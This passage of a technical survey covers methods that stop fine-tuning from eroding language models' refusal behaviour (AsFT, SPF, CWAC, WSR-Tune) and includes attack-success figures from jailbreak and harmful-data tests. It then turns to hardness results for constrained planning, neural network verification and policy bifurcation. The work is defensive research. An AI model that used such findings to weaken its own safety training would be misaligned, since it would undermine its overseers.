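If the subspace contains only the direction (1, 0), for example, an update of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). This is a hard constraint on the update's direction, but the update can be any length, and nobody has proved that every point in the subspace is safe.

Yang and colleagues replaced the projection with a penalty during training, partly because they think that separate projections disrupt features that span several layers. They found that a model stayed safe over long distances along the alignment direction d but lost safety quickly along the direction of harmful updates. Their method, AsFT, minimises

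L_task + λ‖(I − C)Δ‖², with C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

C keeps the part of the update along d, so the penalty applies only to the rest of the update. λ was 1 in the experiments. Unlike SafeLoRA's projection, the penalty is a soft restriction.

Their case for this penalty is weaker than it looks. In Llama-2-7B, harmful updates had an average cosine of 0.0006 with d, and random directions had a cosine of 0.0085, so both were almost at right angles to d. If d is a single vector, the penalty applies to more than 99.99% of the squared length of a random update and slightly more of a harmful one. It therefore acts much like a pull back towards the original weights, whatever the update does.

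AsFT made little difference on clean data. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 clean examples, 2.4% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe with either ordinary fine-tuning or SafeLoRA, compared with 1.6% with AsFT. Task accuracy was about 83% with all three methods. AsFT's larger average advantage over SafeLoRA came mainly from tests with harmful examples mixed into the training data.

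Kim and colleagues tested AsFT on the same chat model as a comparison for their own method. They fine-tuned the model on mathematics and tested it with both direct requests and jailbreaks. AsFT cut the average attack success rate from 20.8% to 5.3%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 41.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 19.7%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, AsFT raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.6% and left the attack success rate almost unchanged. As with other fixed penalties, a penalty strength that works well for one model and task may work badly for another.

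### Removing conflicting gradients

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), the method of Zhang and colleagues, checks every update for conflict. It calculates the task gradient from a batch of 64 examples and a safety gradient from a single refused request. If their inner product is zero or positive, the task step should not raise the safety loss, so SPF leaves it alone. If the inner product is negative, SPF arranges each gradient as matrices and finds the k directions that account for most of the safety gradient. With these directions as the columns of U, the update uses

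G = G_task − UUᵀG_task

Suppose a model has two weights and the safety gradient is (1, 0). SPF leaves a task gradient of (2, 3) unchanged, but changes (−2, 3), which conflicts with the safety gradient, to (0, 3). This restriction is hard for each conflicting gradient, but it does not confine the weights to a fixed region, because SPF finds new directions each time.

Zhang and colleagues chose k ≈ 10 after finding that safety gradients are concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10 largest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for the mathematics gradient and 35% for the code gradient. Gradients from a single example also pointed in nearly the same main directions as those from a full batch. Removing 10 directions from a matrix with 4,096 rows should barely slow learning of the task.

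They fine-tuned three models on harmless data for five passes. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
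| Qwen2.5-7B, database queries | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen on database queries.) Task scores were within half a percentage point of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

With SPF, all three models ended up refusing more harmful requests than before, probably because SPF blocks steps that would raise the safety loss but allows those that happen to lower it. The attack success rate does not measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

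Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage. If the projected step is perpendicular to the safety gradient, only curvature can raise the safety loss, by at most

½ℓη²‖G‖²

per step, where η is the learning rate and ℓ bounds the curvature. Over the whole of training, the expected increase is at most ℓη times the fall in task loss, plus a term for sampling noise. A smaller learning rate therefore means less drift for the same progress on the task.

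The bound assumes that the step is perpendicular to the safety gradient. SPF estimates that gradient from one example and removes only its largest directions, so some conflict can remain. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). If AdamW halves the first coordinate, the step follows (0.5, −1), which conflicts with the safety gradient.

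### Preserving computations on harmful requests

Another approach keeps a layer's output on harmful requests unchanged. SaLoRA applies this to LoRA by projecting updates so that they have no effect on a chosen set of internal activations. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a projection with a penalty on changes in activations, in a method called coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC).

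For a weight matrix W, they collect its inputs X while the aligned model is correctly refusing harmful prompts. The outputs WX stay the same if the change satisfies ΔX = 0. To find such changes, they decompose XXᵀ and keep the directions in which the inputs hardly vary. If these directions are the columns of Û, the method replaces each gradient with

gradient × ÛÛᵀ

Suppose one row of W is (2, 3), and every refused prompt produces an input proportional to (1, 1). The method allows adding (0.5, −0.5) to the row, because the output for (1, 1) stays at 5. But the same change would raise the output by 0.1 for a new harmful prompt whose input is (1, 0.8). The restriction is hard, but it guarantees unchanged outputs only for inputs that are linear combinations of the recorded ones.

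Peng and colleagues argue that restricting weights alone is not enough. To first order, when the weights change by Δ and the input to a layer changes from h to h + v, the change in its output before the activation function is

Wv + Δh

The projection removes the second term for the recorded prompts, but the first remains if the outputs of earlier layers have changed. An exact projection covering every matrix would keep those outputs fixed on the recorded prompts. In CWAC the projection is approximate, and Peng and colleagues construct it for only one matrix in each layer, so the inputs to later layers can still drift.

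The penalty deals with that drift. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, identifies features linked to refusal. Training then minimises

L_task + λ × (average squared change in those features on harmful prompts)

CWAC therefore combines a hard restriction with a penalty. Peng and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two Llama models, with tasks that included mathematics, news classification and medical questions. They report that it kept harmfulness lower than any other method they tested, with little loss of task accuracy.

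### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection can separate harm from usefulness only if the two depend on different directions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the main directions in which the weights changed between the base and aligned models, and those in which the weights changed during training on only safe answers. They then projected later updates onto these directions.

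Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions captured about the same share of useful updates as of harmful ones. Keeping these directions made both kinds of update more effective than keeping random ones, though sometimes only slightly. In Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, harmful training led to a harmfulness score of 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. When they instead removed the main directions from updates trained on mixed data, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions.

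They also compared the updates with each other. The overlap between the updates from safety training and harmful training was never the highest of any pair compared, and was sometimes the lowest. If safety had a subspace of its own, these updates should overlap strongly, because both would act on that subspace, in opposite ways. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations.

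These results most weaken the case for SafeLoRA and AsFT, which rely on the same difference in weights. They are less direct evidence about harmless fine-tuning, since the projection experiments measured harmfulness after training on harmful or mixed data. Ponkshe and colleagues expect linear projections to reduce usefulness about as much as they reduce harm, yet SPF lost almost no task performance in its own tests. The two findings are compatible. Useful updates may use the directions that matter for safety, but if a task can be learned in many ways, training can succeed without 10 of several thousand directions.

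### Whether curvature defeats projection

Springer and colleagues accept that safety depends on a small number of directions. They argue that training will enter them even if the first steps avoid them. If training follows the task gradient g continuously, the weights move in time t by

−tg + ½t²Kg + smaller terms

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions while the second does. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

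- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the safety loss has a curvature of at least λ in each of d directions, and at most ε in all the others together.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the component of g in those d directions is at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** the component of Kg in those directions, weighted by the square root of the safety curvature, is at least γ.

Under these conditions, they prove that movement into the sensitive directions, with the same weighting, is at least ½γt² − εt, up to constant factors and terms of order t³. The safety loss is roughly half the square of this movement, so they conclude that the loss grows as t⁴.

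In an invented example, a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. The task loss is −x − 2xy and the safety loss is ½y². At first the task gradient is nonzero only in x, but as x grows, increasing y also lowers the task loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t², so the safety loss is about ½t⁴ and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

The three conditions do not guarantee this growth. If the safety loss is instead ½(y − x²)², the safe settings lie on a curve. The sensitive direction and its curvature at the starting point do not change, and all three conditions still hold. But training now happens to follow the safe curve closely, so the safety loss grows only as about ½t⁸. At t = 0.1, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

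The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴, and for small t the error can be larger. In a real model, training would match the safe curve this closely only by coincidence, so fourth-power growth may still be common, but it is not inevitable, contrary to what Springer and colleagues claim. Their own appendix, which allows the sensitive directions to turn during training, requires the coupling to outweigh the effect of that turning.

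Their other assumptions are also restrictive. The main proof assumes that the original model is already optimal on safety, although an appendix relaxes this. The result holds only for a short initial period and describes training without projection. In the first example, removing y from every gradient would keep the safety loss at zero.

Projection onto fixed directions can still fail when the safe region bends. In the second example, holding y at 0 while x rises to 1 gives a safety loss of 0.5. If a method instead recalculates the safe direction before each of 100 steps, each raising x by 0.01, y reaches 0.99 and the loss is only 0.00005. Springer and colleagues likewise make an exception for projections that track the changing directions. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to SafeLoRA and CWAC, which use fixed directions, than to SPF, which finds new ones at each conflicting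 step.

Zhang and colleagues published SPF before Springer and colleagues published their work, but their bound covers the same second-order effect. Springer and colleagues give a lower limit on damage without projection, and Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on damage with projection, so both could be true of the same model.

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues found that the safety curvature was concentrated in few directions, as the first condition requires. They did not measure γ, which they say would take too much computation, and they compared finished models, so their results could not reveal a fourth-power law. When they trained all the weights, an overlap score based on ΔᵀFΔ distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but it did not clearly do so with LoRA.

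### The dispute in late 2026

SPF assumes that fine-tuning does its damage through gradients that conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless training examples with high, low and randomly chosen levels of conflict, and all of them weakened refusal to a similar degree. In some tests, 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Choosing low-conflict data is therefore not a reliable defence. The result is less of a problem for SPF, which checks for conflict throughout training. In the two-weight example, there is no conflict until y begins to move.

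Guo and colleagues also found that 49% of the measured safety curvature lay in the directions where it was largest, compared with 27% for a science quiz. But alignment had reduced safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature in one matrix of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for the quiz. A map of sensitive directions made before fine-tuning could therefore understate the risk in the final layers.

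The loss of refusal may cause the rise in curvature, rather than the reverse. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the gradients of fixed refusal answers, and these gradients are small when the model gives such answers a high probability. For a choice between two answers, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusal, so it grows a hundredfold when p falls from 0.99 to 0.9.

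Their experiments on activations give stronger evidence about location. They copied activations between the safe and fine-tuned models and found that the final layers had the most influence on whether the model refused. The signal for refusal was still present after fine-tuning, but a signal for compliance outweighed it. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. LoRA and a training method that favours flat regions both reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew.

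Kim and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that safety and useful learning overlap in the ordinary weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, describes each weight matrix in new coordinates:

W̃ = WU

The columns of U are the main directions of the matrix's inputs on safety examples. WSR-Tune then freezes the coefficients in W̃ that most affect the safety loss, usually 10% of them, and trains the rest. This hard restriction uses a fixed set of directions, so it could in principle fail if the safe region bends.

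In practice it worked fairly well. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, after fine-tuning on mathematics, the results were as follows.

| Method | Attack success rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates. Using the new coordinates lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 percentage points but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Useful protection therefore does not seem to require separating safety cleanly from learning. Kim and colleagues left SPF out of their main comparison, so their results do not show whether frozen coefficients protect a model better than directions that SPF recalculates during training.

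## Limits that hold for every algorithm

Nobody has yet proved that a whole language model stays safe throughout fine-tuning, so the methods in the previous section rely on tests. Better algorithms may change that, but some difficulties come from the problem itself. Finding a safe policy can take an impractical amount of computation, and so can checking whether a trained policy is safe. Sometimes no policy of the chosen form is safe, and then neither a faster computer nor better training will help. These limits rest on different theorems and call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one claim.

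Researchers usually show that finding or checking is hard by proving the problem NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, where "fast" means that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. These results concern the worst cases, so an algorithm may still take seconds on nearly all the inputs engineers give it and centuries on a few.

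### Finding the best safe policy

The problem is not hard in this sense if the limit applies to expected cost, the policy may randomise, and the CMDP has a finite number of states and known dynamics. One can then choose the occupation measure instead of the policy. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s) the probability of starting in s. The problem becomes

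maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B, x ≥ 0, and for every state s′

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The last condition makes the visits to each state match the arrivals there. The objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, for which fast algorithms exist. In each state, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to its x. McMahan credits the result to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it suits problems with few states.

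McMahan and Zhu proved that the problem becomes NP-hard under anytime limits, even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because it contains the knapsack problem. In the knapsack problem, one chooses items to maximise their total value while keeping their total weight within a limit. At each step, the policy either takes the next item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or leaves it.

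Suppose a dispatcher offers the delivery vehicle three extra jobs, one after another. Their rewards are 6, 5 and 5, their costs are 3, 2 and 2, and the limit is 5.

| Jobs accepted | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 16 | 7 |
| The 6 and one of the 5s | 11 | 5 |
| Both 5s | 10 | 4 |
| The 6 only | 6 | 3 |
| One of the 5s | 5 | 2 |

If every episode must stay within the limit, the best reward is 11. If the limit applies only to expected cost, the vehicle can accept both 5s in every episode and the 6 in one episode in three. The average cost is then 4 + 3/3 = 5 and the average reward is 10 + 6/3 = 12, but one episode in three costs 7.

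The expected-cost problem is easy because the vehicle can rank the jobs by reward per unit of cost, which is 2.5 for each of the 5s and 2 for the 6, and accept a fraction of the last one. With a hard limit, the vehicle following this ranking accepts both 5s for a reward of 10, and the 6 no longer fits. In general, a planner has to consider combinations of jobs, and there are 8 combinations for three jobs and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Forbidding randomness under an expected limit also makes the problem a knapsack, because the expected cost is the actual cost when nothing is random. McMahan traces the first proof that computing deterministic policies under expected limits is NP-hard to work by Feinberg in 2000.

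### Making the search fast again

Whole-number costs make the search much easier. With a limit of 5, the running total in the example can take only six values, from 0 to 5. A planner can go through the jobs in order and keep only the best reward for each total, so its work depends on the number of totals rather than the number of combinations.

McMahan and Zhu showed that with one limit, H steps and costs stored to k bits of precision, the costs can add up to at most H × 2^(k+1) different totals. For 100 steps, that is about 51,000 totals at 8 bits but 860 billion at 32 bits. In their tests with 15 steps and random costs, which allowed up to 32,768 totals, the exact method took about a minute.

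McMahan and Zhu reduce the number of totals by rounding each cost down to a multiple of some unit and planning with the rounded costs. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit, but its true total can exceed the limit by up to one unit per step. If the unit in the example is 3, the costs become 3, 0 and 0, so the vehicle accepts all three jobs and spends 7. A smaller unit keeps the overspend small. With an overspend of at most 10%, the method handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds. It is guaranteed to be fast only if no single cost is enormous compared with the budget.

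The planner can stay within the true limit by subtracting the possible excess from it in advance. It is then guaranteed only the best reward achievable under the lower limit. That reward can be much smaller, because the best reward jumps as the limit changes. In the example, it falls from 11 to 10 as soon as the limit drops below 5. In McMahan and Zhu's random test problems of up to 50 steps, the tightened version earned nearly as much reward as the version that could exceed the limit.

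McMahan's 2024 method enforces the cost limit exactly and approximates the reward instead. For each reward target, it searches for the policy that reaches the target at the lowest cost. In the example, a reward of 10 costs 4, a reward of 11 costs 5 and a reward of 16 costs 7, so 11 is the highest target within the limit. Rounding the targets saves time and can lose some reward, but it cannot make the policy exceed the limit.

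Random events make this harder, because the policy has to divide its target among the states that might come next. If two next states are equally likely and the target is 8, the policy could aim for 8 in both, or for 16 in one and 0 in the other. Choosing the best division is itself a knapsack problem, even for a single step. McMahan's method considers the possible next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums. It comes within ε of the best reward in a time proportional to

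H⁷ S⁵ A r³ / ε³

for H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of at most r in size. This is a fixed power of each quantity, so it counts as fast, but the powers are high. For 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions, rewards of up to 1 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 10²¹. McMahan also mentions a quicker version of the rounding. For now, the result matters mainly as a proof that the hardness of the exact problem does not carry over to near-optimal solutions.

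The proof covers deterministic policies in a known CMDP with a finite number of states, actions and steps, under one expected, almost-sure or anytime limit. The rewards must not be too large relative to the size of the problem for an absolute error such as ε, and must not be negative for a percentage error. McMahan excludes chance constraints and combinations of two or more limits because earlier work showed that they have no fast approximation unless every NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

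McMahan and Zhu proved that with two or more anytime limits, computing any feasible policy is NP-hard, however little reward it earns. Suppose the vehicle has two batteries and 30 tasks, each battery holds exactly half the energy that the tasks require, and each task has to run on a single battery. A plan exists only if the tasks can be divided into two groups with equal total energy needs, and deciding whether they can is an NP-hard problem. With one limit, a planner can find the policy that uses the least energy by working backwards from the last step, and if that policy exceeds the limit, every other policy does too.

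Most real machines have limits on several things, such as charge, temperature and distance from people. Allowing each limit to be violated slightly makes planning fast again for any fixed number of limits, but the planning time grows exponentially with that number.

### Checking a trained network

Engineers may want to know whether any input in a given range makes a trained policy produce a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is therefore NP-hard, but anyone can quickly confirm a violation, once found, by running the network on that input. Safety requires showing that there are no violations, and no comparably quick check is known for that.

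The difficulty arises because a small ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks built on this idea. Each input lies between 0 and 1 and stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). Suppose one line of the puzzle reads "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". It fails only if x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true, and a single unit can detect this:

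max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

The unit outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of true and false. Two more units for each statement can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, because max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input for which all these quantities are zero solves the puzzle. A tool that could always check such networks quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, including those with 100 statements and about 10³⁰ combinations.

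Networks trained for practical tasks are rarely this difficult, and the leading tools exploit that by using branch and bound. They first compute a range for the output, much as interval bound propagation does. If the range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into cases and try again. For example, suppose a network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and the output must not exceed 1.5. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the first upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the limit holds. But the second unit is 0 when x is positive and the first is 0 when x is negative, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. Although this example needs only one split, in the worst case every unit needs one, and each split doubles the number of cases.

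### What verification tools can do in 2026

An annual competition compares these tools on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and the main track had 16 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that runs on graphics processors, won that year and again in 2026, when the main track had 24 sets. In 2026 it settled 3,164 problems, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

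The 94% figure is weak evidence about large networks. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and a deliberately simple tool without any splitting settled 1,551 problems. Only 18 problems involve the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Among the image networks in the main track, the two vision transformers are the most similar to language models, but they have at most 76,000 parameters each because their designers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify.

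Verification tools can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained to be robust. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each. For every image, the tool had to determine whether tiny changes to the pixels could alter the classifier's answer. It reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, and those timeouts used about 35 days of computing. On one task, a wider version of a network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, and the share of images with a proof of robustness fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

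The tools also make mistakes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such results. Many tools also treat arithmetic as exact, although computers round at every step, so a proof may not cover behaviour very close to the limit. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, a certificate for a network depends on the correctness of the tool that produced it.

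### From single checks to whole sets

Most of these problems cover a small region around one input, such as a single photograph, but a controller has to be safe in every state it can reach. The usual way to compute the exact set of safe states for a nonlinear system is to divide the state space into a grid and find the cells from which the system can be kept safe. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of combinations does with the parameters in SafeOpt. With 100 values for each variable, six state variables give 10¹² cells, and the 12 that describe a quadrotor's position, orientation and rates of motion give 10²⁴.

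Engineers can avoid the grid by training a second network to label states as safe and then verifying it. The tool must prove that every state labelled safe satisfies the constraint and that the system never leaves the labelled set. The competition includes 12 such problems, with two to six state variables. Another set of problems concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a plane, also with six state variables. In that set, a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proof covers the real machine only as far as the network matches it. Learned labels avoid storing 10¹² cells, but they bring back the NP-hard checking problem, and the labelled set may leave out many safe states.

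Certifying a safe parameter set is harder still, because the tool has to account for the worst combination of input and weights. Checking one trained network is the special case where the set contains a single setting, so the general problem is at least as hard. It also has many more unknowns. For example, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in one of the competition's older benchmarks each have 5 inputs but about 13,000 parameters.

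With fixed weights, a linear programme can check each pattern of active units in a ReLU network, but if the weights can vary, even a single pattern can be a non-convex problem because weights from different layers multiply each other. The certified boxes described earlier avoid this by using loose interval bounds. The latest version of NNV, one of the competing tools, can handle perturbed weights, but all the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe in detail keep the weights fixed and vary the inputs.

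### When no continuous policy works

Sometimes no policy of the chosen type can do the task safely, so any search for one must fail. Suppose vehicles may start anywhere around a pillar and must all reach a depot to its east. From the west side, a vehicle slightly north of the centre line should pass the pillar on the north, and one slightly south of the line should pass on the south. A standard neural network is continuous, meaning that its output changes gradually with its input. Somewhere between the two starting points, it must therefore output an action intermediate between "steer north" and "steer south", which may be to drive straight at the pillar.

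Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the following conditions cannot all hold:

- The policy is continuous, with a limit on how fast its action changes with the state.
- The system's motion is continuous in the same sense.
- The system stays safe from every starting state.
- From every starting state, the system is in the goal region at time T.
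- Any loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without crossing an obstacle.
- The starting states contain a loop that cannot, because it surrounds an obstacle.

Suppose a vehicle starts at every point of a loop around the pillar, and all the vehicles follow the same policy. Nearby vehicles stay close together because the policy and the motion are continuous, so the vehicles still form a closed loop at every later moment. If they all meet the deadline, the loop lies in the goal region at time T, where it can shrink to a point. If no vehicle had touched the pillar either, the original loop would have moved and shrunk to a point without crossing the pillar, which is impossible. At least one vehicle must therefore hit the pillar or miss the deadline.

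The theorem depends on the deadline. A vehicle that can brake could stop in front of the pillar and stay there safely, although it would never reach the depot. The theorem therefore rules out a continuous policy that is both safe and successful from every start, but a safe policy that sometimes fails to reach the depot can still exist. An aircraft that cannot stop in the air doesn't have this option.

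Zou and colleagues also proved a related result for starting states that do not surround the obstacle, such as positions across a road in front of it. From such states, a continuous policy can succeed by always passing the obstacle on the same side. But some vehicles then have to take a longer route than they would under an optimal plan that uses both sides.

### Tests with vehicles and a robot

Zou and colleagues tested this in two simulated driving tasks. In one, the vehicle had to get around a stationary obstacle. In the other, a second vehicle approached from the left at a constant speed, and the policy had to choose between accelerating to pass first and slowing to give way. They compared their own method, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), with SAC and DSAC, two standard algorithms that train continuous policies.

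In ordinary evaluation from random starts, all the methods appeared to meet the safety constraints, and DSAC earned about as much reward as MUPO. But when Zou and colleagues started the vehicle within a centimetre of the centre line, MUPO's policy switched abruptly between steering left and right, while DSAC's changed gradually, which led to a violation. They then ran a mobile robot at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With MUPO's policy, the robot avoided the obstacle from every start they tried.

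The stronger theorem doesn't seem to explain these collisions, because the starting positions, as described, lay across the vehicle's path and did not surround the obstacle. A continuous policy that always passed on the left could have been safe. But the algorithms learned to pass on the nearer side, which earns more reward, and a continuous policy that does this must fail from some starting position between those where it passes on the left and those where it passes on the right.

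MUPO's network outputs several weighted bell curves, and the vehicle uses the mean of the curve with the largest weight. Suppose one curve has a mean of 0.3 radians to the left and another 0.3 radians to the right. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the vehicle steers left, and with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, it steers right. The steering can therefore jump even though the means and weights change continuously. Zou and colleagues also limit how steeply the network's outputs can change, so that jumps come from switching between curves and not from a steep change in one curve's mean.

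This removes one reason why a policy must fail, but it does not guarantee safety. MUPO handles the constraints with a penalty on the reward, so it has the weaknesses of penalties described earlier. Near the switching point, a small error in the measured position can also change which side the policy chooses. If the measurements keep fluctuating, the choice could switch repeatedly as the vehicle approaches, unless the policy stores its first choice.

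### How much the failing starts matter

Zou and colleagues note that the starts that lead to violations are "a minute fraction" of all states, which they think is why earlier researchers missed the problem. This might suggest that the theorem has little practical importance, particularly as a continuous policy can be steep. In an invented example, a vehicle must steer by at least 0.2 radians to clear an obstacle, and its policy steers by 20 radians per metre of distance from the centre line, up to some maximum. The policy fails only within 1 centimetre of the line. If starts are spread evenly over a road 4 metres wide, that is 0.5% of them, and 100 random tests would miss the problem 61% of the time. A policy ten times as steep would fail only within 1 millimetre of the line.

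A chance constraint that tolerates failure in 1% of episodes allows this, but a constraint that covers every start does not, however narrow the failing strip is. Starting positions are also unlikely to be evenly spread. In the first driving task, the vehicle is supposed to follow a path that leads directly to the obstacle, so a vehicle that follows it well will often be close to the centre line. The fraction of journeys that fail can therefore be far larger than the fraction of states that fail.

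### Which premise each method drops

A hardness or impossibility theorem applies only when all its premises hold, and each practical method drops at least one of them.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| CPO and Lagrangian training | A limit on every episode (they limit the average), and a guarantee of finding the best policy |
| McMahan and Zhu's rounding | Exact compliance with the budget |
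| McMahan's approximation | The last ε of reward, and any second limit |
| Filters with a convex safe set | Some actions that are in fact safe |
| Interval bounds over a box of weights | Certificates for some boxes that are in fact safe |
| SafeOpt | Certainty (its guarantee holds with high probability) |
| Weight restrictions for language models | A certificate of any kind |
| MUPO | Continuity of the policy |

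A method that avoids one theorem by dropping a premise may still be subject to another. A filter that projects onto a convex safe set avoids a difficult search, but if the set changes gradually with the state, the filtered policy is still continuous, so it must fail to get some vehicle around the pillar to the depot on time. Projecting onto the true safe set, which has a separate piece for each side of the pillar, can give the policy the jump it needs, but engineers then have to compute a non-convex set and decide what the vehicle does when both sides are equally close.

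## What constraint satisfaction costs in task performance

A policy that meets its constraints usually performs its task less well than one trained without them. Part of this difference may come from an unnecessarily small safe set or poor training, and better methods could recover that part, but people often attribute the whole difference to safety.

### Three sources of lost performance

In a hypothetical case, the best unconstrained policy for the delivery vehicle scores 100, and the best policy that meets the safety constraint scores 90. The engineers cannot compute the safe set exactly, so they enforce a smaller one, in which the best policy scores 80. Training produces a policy that scores 70.

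| Policy | Score | Points lost | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without the constraint | 100 | – | – |
| Best that meets the constraint | 90 | 10 | Real conflict between task and constraint |
| Best in the enforced set | 80 | 10 | Conservatism |
| The one that training found | 70 | 10 | Optimiser failure |

Engineers can measure optimiser failure by keeping the enforced set fixed and changing only the search, for instance by training longer, adjusting the optimiser's settings or starting from a different policy. If the score rises from 70 to 78, at least 8 of the lost points were due to the optimiser.

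To measure the conservatism of an approximate safe set, researchers should change only the set, for instance by replacing it with the exact safe set on a system small enough to compute the exact set. They also need to find the best policy in each set, because one set may be easier to search than the other.

The real conflict between task reward and a constraint is the difference between the best achievable reward with and without the true constraint. Linear programming can compute both exactly in a small CMDP with a limit on expected cost. In the earlier dispatcher example, the hard limit lowers the best reward from 16 to 11, so the conflict is 5 however good the planner is.

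Most studies compare a constrained training run with an unconstrained one. In the invented case, where the constrained run scores 70, this gives a loss of 30 if the unconstrained run reaches 100. If the unconstrained run reaches only 75, the loss appears to be 5, and if it reaches only 65, the constraint appears to help. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable score, because every policy that meets it was also available without it. When a constrained run scores higher, the unconstrained run must have fallen short of the best score available to it.

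### What the multiplier measures

Suppose the best score within a cost limit B is

100 − (30 − B)²/40

for limits up to 30, which is the cost of the best unconstrained policy. At the true limit of 10, the best score is 90. The exact Lagrange multiplier is the slope of this curve, (30 − B)/20, which is 1 at that limit.

Integrating the multiplier over limits from 10 to 30 gives 10, the full loss from real conflict. Multiplying its current value of 1 by the distance of 20 would overstate the loss as 20, because the multiplier falls as the limit is relaxed.

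The multiplier does not measure the other two losses. If the engineers enforce a limit of 1.7 to be cautious when the true limit is 10, the best score drops to 80 and the exact multiplier becomes 1.4. That is the correct slope of the best score at a limit of 1.7, but it does not reflect how far 1.7 is from the true limit. The multiplier does not measure the loss from optimiser failure either, because it equals the slope only at the optimum. In Lagrangian training, λ may be far from the slope when training stops.

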